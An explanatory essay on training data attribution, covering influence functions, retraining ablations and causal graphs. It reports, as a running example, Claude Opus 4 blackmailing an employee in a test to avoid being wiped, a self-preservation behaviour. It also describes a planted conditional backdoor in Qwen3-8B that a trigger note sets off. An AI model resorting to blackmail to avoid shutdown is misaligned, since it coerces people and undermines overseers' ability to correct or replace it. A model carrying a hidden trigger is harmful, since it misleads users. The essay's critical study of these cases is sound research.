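# Structural uncertainty when attributing model behaviours to training data

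## Attribution claims, ablations and causal graphs

Training data attribution means estimating how much particular training data contributed to a particular behaviour of a trained model. The data may be a single document, a genre of text or a set of graded answers, and the behaviour may be anything from stating a correct fact to using a verbal tic or making a threat. Developers want these estimates because if they know which data caused a fault, they can try to fix it by changing that data. An attribution claim is a causal claim, because it implies that the model would have behaved differently if the data had been different. Nobody can observe this directly, since the model was trained only once, on the data it had. Anyone who makes such a claim therefore relies on assumptions about how data, training and testing affect one another, often without writing them down.

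### A claim about blackmail

In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of why its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test. The year before, its researchers had put models from several developers into invented workplace dilemmas. In the one that led to blackmail, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's training for good conduct might have accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or training for other skills might have generalized badly. The third possibility was that the safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, had left a gap, so that a model working on its own with software tools fell back on habits from pretraining. They now think the third explanation is "largely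 responsible", and add that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic was firmer in public, where Euronews (2026) quoted it as believing that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text" that portrays AI as evil.

The firmer sentence is true only if a Claude 4 trained without the offending text, but otherwise in the same way, would blackmail less. Kutasov and colleagues report no such run. They instead took a model fresh from its first stage of training and trained it further on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of invented stories about well-behaved AIs. It showed less misconduct than a model that had skipped the stories. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that such documents reduce blackmail,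 but much weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because documents can reduce a behaviour that their absence did not cause.

The two rival explanations would also have to be wrong. The post's evidence against them is that conduct kept improving during a later stage of training, even in a model with no special documents. But Anthropic picked the exercises in that stage because they target harmlessness, so the result is some evidence about whether safety training was to blame and rather little about whether training for other skills was. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tice and colleagues (2026) found that training on synthetic documents about AI misalignment increases misaligned behaviour. Text of the suspected kind can therefore have the suspected effect, but whether it did in Claude 4, and how much of the blackmail it accounts for, remains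 open.

### How a training run turns data into behaviour

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that convert text into probabilities for the next token. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights. It begins with a corpus, mostly text from the internet, which developers curate by filtering, removing duplicates and choosing the proportions of different kinds of text. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety documentation for the model of that name, describes filters that reduce personal information and classifiers that screen out some harmful material. A document that a filter discards cannot affect the weights, however common it is online.

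The weights start either at random values or at the values from an earlier run. The training program then feeds in the data in batches, in a certain order. For each batch, an algorithm called the optimizer calculates a small change to each weight that would have improved the predictions, and applies it. The optimizer's settings include the step size (the learning rate), and it keeps a running record of earlier steps (the optimizer state). Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a document's effect on the model depends on the data the model has already been trained on.

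This first long stage, pretraining, yields a base model, which later training turns into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic added its stories between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

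A trained model produces no behaviour until someone prompts it, and a scorer must then turn the reply into a behaviour measure, the number that stands for the behaviour. The prompt and the scorer both affect that number more than one might expect. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, with the same weights and training data, misbehaved considerably more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

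### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather is a correlation between the behaviour and its suspected cause. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, wrote more and more about goblins and gremlins. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was roughly 78 times the rate elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. As the words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, their use also rose in nearly the same proportion without it. Comparing answers to the same problem gives much better evidence than a raw correlation, and OpenAI's account is persuasive, but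 the post doesn't report retraining a model without that reward. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more than its predecessor. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, since many examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained the words, but the figures don't test that account.

Attribution scores are numbers that an algorithm assigns to individual training examples to rank them by their contribution to a behaviour, usually without retraining the model. The best-known method, the influence function, approximates the effect of giving one example slightly more weight in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended it to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* represents both the change in behaviour and each training example as vectors of the model's internal activations,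 and matches them by the angle between them. Another language model can also read and judge each example. Scores make it possible to search a whole dataset for examples that may have contributed to the behaviour. However, different methods often produce incompatible rankings for the same model and data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that this is partly because the methods estimate different counterfactual effects.

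The third kind of evidence is retraining on changed data, or ablation. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model learns a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from documents that mention both terms. They took saved copies of the OLMo 2 models from early in pretraining, restored the optimizer state, replaced the documents in which the two terms appear together, and resumed training with everything else in its original order. Replacing between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents lowered accuracy on the target facts, but accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, up to 43.7% of the batch. Joint mentions are therefore only part of the cause of the learning, which correlation alone could not have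 shown. The team also repeated identical runs and got slightly different models each time, which they attributed to noise from spreading the computation over many processors, so a single retrained model is weak evidence for a small effect.

Researchers often combine scores with retraining. The usual check, described in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, is to score every example, remove the top scorers, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing a random set. But retraining is expensive, and outsiders can do it only if the developer releases the data and intermediate weights, so only the companies behind Claude and ChatGPT can run the experiment on those models. Ai2, the institute behind the OLMo models, makes outsiders' need for this access a main argument for openness.

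### Causal graphs

Epidemiologists have long had to draw causal conclusions without the ideal experiment, and they use causal graphs to show the assumptions this requires. In a causal graph, or directed acyclic graph (DAG), each variable is a node, each assumed direct cause is an arrow, and no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. *How to use directed acyclic graphs* (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025) gives the example of heavy drinking and death, with an arrow from drinking to death and arrows from socioeconomic position to both. Because socioeconomic position affects both, drinkers and non-drinkers would die at different rates even if alcohol were harmless.

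Socioeconomic position is a **confounder** here because it affects both drinking, the supposed cause, and death, the outcome. Researchers can correct for it by comparing people in similar positions. The variables that a researcher must control for under a given graph form the **adjustment set**. If quality of diet also affects both drinking and death, the set must include diet, and if nobody recorded diet, the available data cannot remove the bias.

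Now suppose that heavy drinkers eat more fast food and that fast food shortens lives. Fast food is then a **mediator**, a variable through which the cause acts. The **total effect** of drinking includes all the paths, including the one through fast food. The **direct effect** is what remains when fast food is held fixed. A researcher who adjusts for fast food when estimating the total effect will leave out the part that acts through fast food.

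A **collider** is a variable that two others cause, and adjusting for it introduces bias. Feeney and colleagues imagine a study restricted to people over 65. Heavy drinkers and people who have died are both less likely to enter it. Selecting on entry can therefore produce an association between drinking and death that isn't due to alcohol's effects. An **effect modifier** changes how large an effect is, as age might. An ordinary causal graph doesn't show this because its arrows don't represent effect sizes.

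In the goblin case, the Nerdy prompt is a confounder because it determined when the reward applied and also told the model to be playful, which could raise the number of goblins by itself. OpenAI thinks that answers shaped by the reward went back into later training, which would make the fine-tuning data a mediator. The company sensibly removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the data, but a later fall in goblins therefore could not show how much of the reward's effect was direct. A release decision could be a collider. If a company releases only models that do well on either coding or safety tests, the two kinds of score may be negatively correlated among released models even though neither affects the other. On Anthropic's account of the blackmail case, old stories about hostile AIs matter most where later safety training left a gap, so the coverage of that training is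 an effect modifier.

Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, drew a graph for a training experiment small enough to control completely. Their texts come from probabilistic automata, simple machines that emit strings of symbols at random according to fixed rules. The graph has four nodes:

automaton → dataset → trained model → performance

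The question is whether more examples of a task make a model better at it. The automaton confounds this relationship because it affects both how many examples appear and how hard the task is. A further arrow runs directly from the automaton to performance, because performance is measured by how closely the model matches the automaton.

The experiment turns on the difference between observing a value and setting it. To observe is to collect the datasets that happen to contain N examples. To set is to force every automaton to produce a dataset with N examples, which causal theorists write as do(N). With M for performance and a for the automaton, the two calculations are:

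P(M | N) = Σₐ P(M | N, a) · P(a | N)

P(M | do(N)) = Σₐ P(M | N, a) · P(a)

Only the last factor differs. The first line gives more weight to automata that naturally produce N examples. In an invented example, half of all automata are easy and half are hard, and a model scores 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.5 on the hard ones however many examples it sees. Easy automata yield many examples 80% of the time, and hard ones 20%. The average score is then 0.82 among datasets with many examples and 0.58 among those with few. Intervening to set the number of examples gives an average of 0.70 either way, so the number correlates strongly with the score but has no effect on it. The real experiments were less tidy, but in one of them, which used a large collection of automata, the correlational and causal trends ran in opposite directions.

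The arrows that a causal graph leaves out matter at least as much as those it contains. Didelez, in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, explains that an arrow means only that we cannot rule out a direct effect, so we should omit one only when we are certain there is none. The automaton graph assumes that the automaton affects the trained model only through the dataset. That assumption is safe when the experimenters fix the training settings, but not if someone tunes the learning rate separately for each corpus. In the blackmail case, attributing the behaviour to the original text alone means removing the arrow from skills training to blackmail, and there is little evidence for doing so. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, notes that leaving out a node is also an assumption, and advises presenting several graphs and analysing each when experts disagree.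 Uncertainty over which graph is right is structural uncertainty, and a larger sample does not by itself reduce it.

OpenAI describes the goblins as a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs become training data and that data makes such outputs more likely. A causal graph cannot contain loops, so each round needs its own nodes, with one round's outputs pointing to the next round's data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats this feedback as part of the effect being measured, since changing one example may change the data that a model learning from its own outputs later produces for itself.

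An **estimand** is the exact counterfactual quantity a study is meant to measure, stated before any method of computing it. An **estimator** is a procedure that approximates an estimand. For the claim Euronews quoted, a reasonable estimand would be the difference in blackmail rate between Claude 4 as Anthropic trained it and a Claude 4 trained on the same corpus without the stories of hostile AIs, with every later training stage rerun. Anthropic's experiments estimate a different quantity, the effect of adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training of a model already trained on the hostile ones.

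## What an attribution score estimates

The claim about hostile AI stories compares Claude 4 with a model retrained without those stories. An attribution score also compares an existing model with a hypothetical one, but the hypothetical model is usually stranger than a retrained one. A common score estimates how the probability of one sample reply would change if one document counted very slightly less in training and the weights shifted a little from their current values. Researchers often report this number as "influence" without saying which comparison they made.

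### Three choices behind every score

Li and colleagues define influence as an estimand that depends on three choices. One is the behaviour measure, B, taken on a query q. Another is the intervention on training example k, such as deleting it or giving it more weight. The last is the counterfactual training process, which turns that intervention into a second model and may be anything from a complete retraining to a single extra step of the optimizer. Influence is then

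I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)]

where θ stands for the weights of the actual model, θₖ for those of the second model, and E for an average over any randomness in training or testing. If the intervention deletes the example, a negative value means that the example supported the behaviour. If the intervention adds weight, a positive value does.

Most estimators have all three choices built in. The classification below comes from Li and colleagues. Its "query loss" is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a chosen reply, so the loss is low when that probability is high.

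| Estimator | Behaviour measure | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output of a linear readout for the query | Add an artificial loss | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Query loss | Add weight | One step |
| Trajectory methods, such as TracIn | Query loss | Add weight | Steps summed over saved copies of the model |
| Influence function | Query loss | Add infinitesimal weight | Re-optimization near the current weights |
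| Leave-one-out | The query behaviour itself | Remove the example | Retraining |

No two rows match in every column, so even with perfect arithmetic there is no reason to expect the methods to rank examples alike.

The top row is the least obvious, because a similarity score involves no training. It is the product of the model's internal features for the query and its features for the training example. Li and colleagues show that this product is nevertheless the exact effect of an odd experiment. The experiment freezes the features, adds a linear output on top of them, and takes one training step that raises the output for the training example, whatever its label. The output for the query then rises in proportion to the similarity. A photograph of a cat therefore gets the same score whether its label is "cat" or "truck".

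Gradient similarity uses the label. The gradient of a loss, ∇L, is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. A training step of size η on example k moves the weights by −η∇Lₖ, which changes the behaviour measure B by about −η∇B·∇Lₖ. The influence function also accounts for how the other training examples would counteract this change in the weights.

### Deriving the influence function

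Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the standard derivation. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss over n examples, J(θ) = (1/n) Σ Lᵢ(θ). Now reduce the weight of example k by a small amount ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes

J(θ) − εLₖ(θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original objective, and at ε = 1/n the example has dropped out. Write θ(ε) for the minimum at each value in between. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

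∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇Lₖ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε − ∇Lₖ(θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇Lₖ(θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by 1/n gives the approximate movement of the weights when the example disappears, and multiplying by the gradient of the behaviour measure turns that movement into a change in behaviour:

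change in B ≈ (1/n) ∇B(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lₖ(θ*)

The gradient ∇Lₖ measures how strongly example k pulls on the weights in each direction. The inverse Hessian determines how far the weights move when the example is removed. They move far in flat directions, where the loss on the other examples barely changes, and very little in steep ones.

The simplest model for checking this formula is a mean. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and let the loss on each be half its squared distance from the estimate θ. The mean, 4, minimises the total loss. The gradient for a number x is (mean − x) and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing x changes the estimate by (mean − x)/n. The exact change is (mean − x)/(n − 1).

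| Number removed | New mean | Exact change | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | +0.75 | +0.60 |
| 2 | 4.50 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 4.25 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.50 | −1.50 | −1.20 |

The approximation falls short because it keeps the curvature at 1, whereas removing one of the five numbers reduces it to 4/5. The shortfall is the same proportion in every row, so the ranking is exactly right, and with a million numbers the shortfall would be negligible. Influence functions work best in cases like this, where the loss has a single minimum and training has reached it.

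The same five numbers show that attribution scores depend heavily on the behaviour measure. Suppose the measure is the estimate's squared error on a test value of 4, rather than the estimate itself. The model already predicts that value exactly, so ∇B is zero and the formula gives all five numbers an influence of zero. Yet removing the 10 would raise the squared error from 0 to 2.25.

Small changes to the formula can also change what the score estimates. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) follows a common practice for language models and divides each gradient by its length, so that a few examples with enormous gradients don't dominate the ranking. In the table above, the scores for 1, 2 and 3 would become identical, because in one dimension only a gradient's sign would remain. With millions of weights, the direction still carries plenty of information, but the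 score no longer estimates how much would change if the example were removed.

### Exact rankings that disagree

Two methods can disagree because they estimate different quantities, which Li and colleagues call specification mismatch, or because at least one estimates its quantity badly, which they call approximation error. To separate these, they needed a model small enough that they could compute the counterfactuals accurately. They used a regularized logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Its loss has only one minimum, so the result doesn't depend on where training starts. Each run had 20,000 training images, and for each of 1,000 queries the team ranked 1,000 candidate images by influence. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

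The first comparison changed only the behaviour measure. Ranking by the change in query loss and ranking by the change in the query's logit gave a τ of only 0.41. The logit is the raw score for a class before the model converts its scores into probabilities. Loss agreed better, with a τ of 0.75, with the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class. A softer version of the margin, which pools all the other classes, gave exactly the same ranking as loss because each is a monotone function of the other.

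Changing only the intervention reduced agreement less. Exact removal and a tiny increase in weight agreed at 0.98, but agreement fell to 0.77 for a large increase. The training process made the greatest difference. One optimizer step and five steps gave nearly the same ranking (0.96), but one step and infinitesimal re-optimization, the influence function's process, were almost unrelated (0.04). This last result casts doubt on the use of gradient similarity as a less compute-intensive approximation of the influence function.

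Logistic regression is a very easy case, so the team repeated the comparisons on a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the pattern held, but the effect of the intervention changed. A local version of removal and an increase in weight now gave unrelated rankings, with τ between −0.05 and 0.06.

They then held the specification fixed and compared each first-order formula with the exact result of the same update. Agreement fell as the updates grew for query loss and the margin, because both are nonlinear functions of the weights. It stayed high for the logit, which in logistic regression is a linear function of the weights. The size of the approximation error therefore also depends on the behaviour measure, so the two sources of disagreement are distinct in principle but do not vary independently.

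### Loss is a poor stand-in for many behaviours

No one can compute exact counterfactuals for every example in a larger model, so Li and colleagues planted faults in the data and checked whether the scores found them. In one experiment, they corrupted 20% of the labels on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the result. Another 5,000 correctly labelled photographs represented the behaviour they wanted, and each method ranked the training images by their estimated harm to that behaviour. Li and colleagues scored the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.2 here for a random one.

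TracIn adds up gradient similarities over copies of the model saved during training. It scored 0.349 when behaviour was measured by loss on the trusted photographs and 0.602 when it was measured by the logit of the correct class. Removing the tenth of examples it ranked highest and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and 1.1 with the loss. Removing a random tenth lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

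With LiSSA, which approximates the inverse Hessian, switching from loss to logit reduced performance from 0.535 to 0.421, and the margin did best at 0.587. If the logit were a better statement of what a user wants to know, it should have done better with every method. These results must therefore mix the two sources of disagreement, and they support the narrower conclusion that users should choose the measure and the estimator together and test the pair.

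The language-model experiment is closer to the cases that worry developers. The team fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of them, the context was labelled as a review set and contained a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the same note in a practice set, with the right answer. The model learned this conditional backdoor, giving the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of test questions with both the note and the review-set label. A good attribution method should find the poisoned examples without flagging the harmless ones that contain the same note.

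With loss averaged over the whole response as the behaviour measure, TracIn's AUPRC was 0.481 and varied widely between the three training runs. With the logit of the answer token as the measure, it was 0.872, compared with about 0.1 for a random ranking. Averaging most likely lowered the score because the poison changes only the final letter of a response that is mostly explanation, so that letter has little effect on the average. With loss over the explanation alone, TracIn did no better than chance.

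The team also retrained the model without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest. With the answer logit, the backdoor's success rate fell to 5.3%, almost as low as after removing all the poison (5.0%), although about 80 poisoned examples were still in the data. With response loss, it fell only to 56% on average. Retraining gives much better evidence than the detection score because it tests a causal claim about the selected set. However, a good measure is not always enough. Three other gradient methods scored only 0.18 to 0.22 with the answer logit, and removing the examples they selected left the backdoor almost untouched. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain similarity of internal features (0.626) did better than TracIn with the logit (0.464).

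The answer logit isn't the right measure for every fault either. In a companion test, the team corrupted the answers in some examples and swapped the explanations in others. Measures based on the answer token detected the wrong answers with AUPRC between 0.64 and 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for loss on the explanation. Explanation loss worked better for detecting the swapped explanations, where simple gradient similarity scored 0.596 with explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

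Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found another weakness in loss. If a model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual loss (cross-entropy) equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of that gradient. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and many misleading lookalikes, gradient similarity recovered 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, and also scoring each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100%. Across methods and datasets, the two changes together improved recall by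 35 to 72 percentage points.

This result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of influence scores. Yu and colleagues changed the loss for the training documents too, and the model had never trained on log-odds, so the new score describes a step that training would not have taken. Yet on an existing benchmark of real facts, the log-odds version was also up to 4.9 times better at picking documents whose removal matters when the model is retrained. Plausibly, this is because a fact the model now predicts perfectly has almost no gradient left, regardless of what the documents did when the model first learned it. The error in the five-number example also came from a gradient of zero at a point where the model was already right.

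### What influence functions approximate in deep networks

Koh and Liang brought the influence function from statistics to machine learning in 2017. By 2020 other researchers had compared its predictions with the results of retraining neural networks, found a poor match, and called the method fragile. Bae and colleagues replied that retraining was the wrong comparison, and that this explained much of the apparent failure.

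Bae and colleagues divided the mismatch between the formula and retraining into five parts. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the formula describes movement near the current one, whereas retraining starts afresh and may end at another. The Hessian often has no inverse, so practitioners add a constant λ to its diagonal. This is called damping, and it has the same effect as a penalty for moving the weights. Most training also stops before it reaches a minimum, so part of the change on retraining comes from training for longer. Bae and colleagues call these three differences gaps. The other two parts, which they call errors, come from approximating a curved response with a straight line and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. On networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer language model, the gaps were much larger than the errors.

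In place of leave-one-out they proposed a target that has the gaps built in, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights θ that minimize

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εLₖ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the current weights, f is the model's output, and D is a measure of distance between two outputs, derived from the loss. In words: make the model worse on example k, while keeping its predictions on all the training data, and its weights, close to what they are now.

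To test this, the team trained small networks on handwritten digits, deleted 20 random examples one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the measured ones. For a simple network, the influence function's predictions had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the current weights, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For the deeper ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. With only 20 deletions, the −0.55 is probably noise, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01, but the gap between the PBRF and retraining is too large to be noise.

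Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions were "giving accurate answers to a different question than is normally assumed". This is correct and settled a confused argument, but it defends influence functions only for people who can use the answer to that different question. Someone searching for mislabelled images can, because it hardly matters to them whether the model used for comparison was retrained or only adjusted slightly under a constraint. But someone who says that a genre of stories caused a model to blackmail is making a claim about what retraining without those stories would produce, so every gap between the influence estimate and the result of retraining is an error in the evidence for that claim.

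*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* later adopted the PBRF as its target for large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) still uses it, instead of retraining, as the reference for judging estimates. Close agreement with the PBRF is not evidence about what retraining would do. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* draws a general rule from the episode, which is to fix the target before judging the approximation.

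Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, gave the formula a second justification, which doesn't need a single minimum. They start from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of reweighting an example through every step of a training run. If r is the effect on the weights so far, then averaged over random batches each step turns it into

r − ηHr + (η/n)∇Lₖ

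The middle term is the opposing effect of all the data, and the last is the new contribution from example k. If training continues until the two balance, then Hr = (1/n)∇Lₖ, so r = (1/n)H⁻¹∇Lₖ, which is the influence function again. This sketch treats H and the gradient as constant. The paper proves a more careful version, in which influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough.

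*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) points out that an influence function depends only on the final weights, so it cannot reflect the details of the optimizer or when an example appeared in training. For a model trained in stages, an influence function treats the final weights as optimal for the data of every stage at once. That is a bad assumption for the blackmail case, because the suspected stories came in pretraining and much other training followed.

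### One fixed model or a retrained one

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through the whole training run exactly, without assuming that the run had settled at a minimum. Most attribution research estimates how a newly trained model would behave on average if some data were missing, whereas *MAGIC* estimates how this particular model would have turned out, with the same initial weights and the same order of data. This removes randomness between runs from the comparison, so a perfect prediction becomes possible in principle.

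Tests of MAGIC removed random 1% subsets of the data and retrained the model. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where the best earlier methods managed about 0.25. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model, fine-tuned on instructions, where earlier methods did no better than chance. These results change how to interpret the findings of Bae and colleagues. Influence, in the sense of a first-order derivative, can predict retraining in a deep network very well, and the earlier failure came from the formula used at the final weights. However, MAGIC needs the complete training procedure, adjusted where necessary so that the outcome varies smoothly with the data weights. Its tests also removed random subsets, and removing a whole genre of text is a more drastic change.

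Outsiders usually have only the finished model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that they should therefore ask how sensitive the model is to an example now, rather than what the example contributed to it. Their reference experiment trains the finished model further, once on all the data and once without example i, and takes the difference in behaviour, averaged over random orders of the data. This comparison removes the effect of the extra training itself. They show that gradient similarity and influence functions both approximate this experiment. Gradient similarity was sometimes very accurate at first but deteriorated with further training, while influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as gradient similarity at its best.

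Sensitivity and contribution can easily differ. If a hundred documents state the same fact, a finished model may be insensitive to any one of them, although it would never have learned the fact if all hundred had been missing. For blackmail, sensitivity means whether the finished Claude would blackmail more or less after a little more training on a given story. Anthropic might well want to know that when planning the next round of training, but it would not show where the behaviour came from.

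Researchers can also study a fixed model without further training. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built a language model whose predictions are sums of contributions from a small number of prototypes, vectors that training keeps close to clusters of training text. A user can see which prototypes contributed to a word, look up the text near them, and turn them down. Turning down 86 of 16,384 prototypes, chosen for their sexual vocabulary, lowered the average rating for sexual content from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 2 and left the rated quality of the writing unchanged.

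The experiment shows that the model causally relies on those prototypes when it writes sexual text. It does not show that this effectively removes the impact of subsets of the data, as Ley and colleagues describe it. A model that had never seen the corresponding documents would have developed different internal features and might have learned the vocabulary from other text. In their discussion of future work, Ley and colleagues distinguish their question about a fixed model from the question of what would change after retraining, and they call for retraining studies.

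For some purposes, the fixed model is the right one to study. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, want to show a user a few training examples that explain one output. They use the PBRF, which they call prediction-constrained influence, arguing that an explanation of an output stops making sense if the model changes so much that it would no longer produce that output. This argument works for explaining outputs, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which documents to delete from the next training corpus.

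### Telling a mismatch from a mistake

When two scores disagree, the next step is to compare each with an accurate calculation of the quantity it is supposed to estimate. If both are accurate, they estimate different quantities, and the user has to decide which one matters. If the scores share a specification, at least one is wrong, but as Li and colleagues note, the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which.

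For language-model pretraining, such a calculation usually takes too much compute, so researchers check whether the top-ranked examples look relevant instead. Sindlinger and colleagues made that check much stricter. They took a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and trained one model on a corpus that contained it and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed it. They looked for test pairs on which only the first model preferred the correct sentence, which is good evidence that it had learned the pattern from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether influence scores ranked the removed sentences highly. They did the same for facts, with models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

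Such a miss may be an approximation error, or the score may be accurate but the behaviour measure wrong. The loss on "the boy hurt himself" covers the whole sentence, so a story about boys getting hurt can lower it without teaching anything about pronouns. To reduce this problem, Sindlinger and colleagues also scored each training example against the incorrect version, "the boy hurt herself", and took the difference between the two scores. The sentences differ only in the pronoun, so this difference comes much closer to measuring the grammar.

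## Structural uncertainty and rival causal graphs

Documents in a training corpus, unlike the paired sentences about the boy who hurt himself, differ in subject, format, length and quality all at once. Removing a set of them therefore changes several properties of the corpus, and even a perfectly accurate estimate of the effect doesn't show which property caused it. Each possible explanation corresponds to a different causal graph.

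### Uncertainty about the arrows

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) distinguishes **structural uncertainty**, which is uncertainty about which causal graph is right, from uncertainty about the size of an effect within one graph. In its example, a government agency has data showing that people who attend job training are more likely to find work. Expanding the programme will help if training improves people's prospects, but will achieve nothing if people with good prospects are just more likely to sign up. Both graphs fit the correlation. If the agency thinks the graph in which training helps is 60% likely but acts as if it were certain, it ignores a 40% chance that the effect is zero.

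*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring graphs from data, uses three variables to show why a larger sample may not settle the matter. With linear effects and normally distributed noise, these graphs can produce identical data:

X → M → W

X ← M → W

X ← M ← W

In the top graph, raising X by one unit changes W by the product of the two arrows' coefficients. In the other two it changes W by nothing, and no amount of observation can tell the analyst which of these answers is right. The survey splits the total uncertainty about an effect τ into two terms:

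Var(τ | data) = E[Var(τ | G, data)] + Var[E(τ | G, data)]

G is the graph, and the outer E and Var are taken over the possible graphs, weighted by their probability given the data. The first term is the average uncertainty within a graph, and the second measures how much the best estimate varies between graphs. Suppose two graphs are equally likely and give estimates of 12 points and 0 points for the effect of removing a dataset, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. The within-graph term is 1 and the between-graph term is 36. A researcher who uses only one graph will report a standard deviation of 1 point, when the standard deviation across both graphs is about 6 points.

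A **rival graph** is a plausible alternative causal graph that would change the conclusion or its interpretation. Some disputes over arrows matter less, because two graphs can differ in an arrow and still imply the same effect.

Attribution studies face other kinds of uncertainty too, and each needs a different remedy.

| Uncertainty | Example in training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | On 100 test prompts, a blackmail rate of 65% has a standard error of about 5 points | More prompts |
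| Seed noise | Two runs on the same data produce different models | More runs on each dataset |
| Approximation error | An influence function predicts a change of −1.20 where the exact change is −1.50 | A more exact calculation |
| Unclear estimand | "Influence" may mean the effect of one extra training step or of retraining without the example | A definition before any calculation |
| Structural uncertainty | Removing flagged documents reduces a behaviour, but most of them were also dialogues | An experiment whose result the rival graphs predict differently |

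Seed noise is hardest to exclude when the question concerns a single example. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) argues that a true counterfactual then needs two runs that match bit for bit until one row of one batch differs, with no randomness afterwards. Its experiments insert a 194-token passage into one of the 256 rows in a batch, at step 200 of 9,536. This design removes seed noise from the comparison, but the result is still for one seed, whereas the estimand that Li and colleagues define averages over seeds. The design does not reduce structural uncertainty, because the passage's subject, style and vocabulary all enter the run together and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

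### A root graph for a training run

The root graph is the one that an attribution claim takes for granted. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues could draw theirs with four nodes because a simple machine generated all their data. For a commercial language model, the main line is

developer's choices → dataset → weights → behaviour measure

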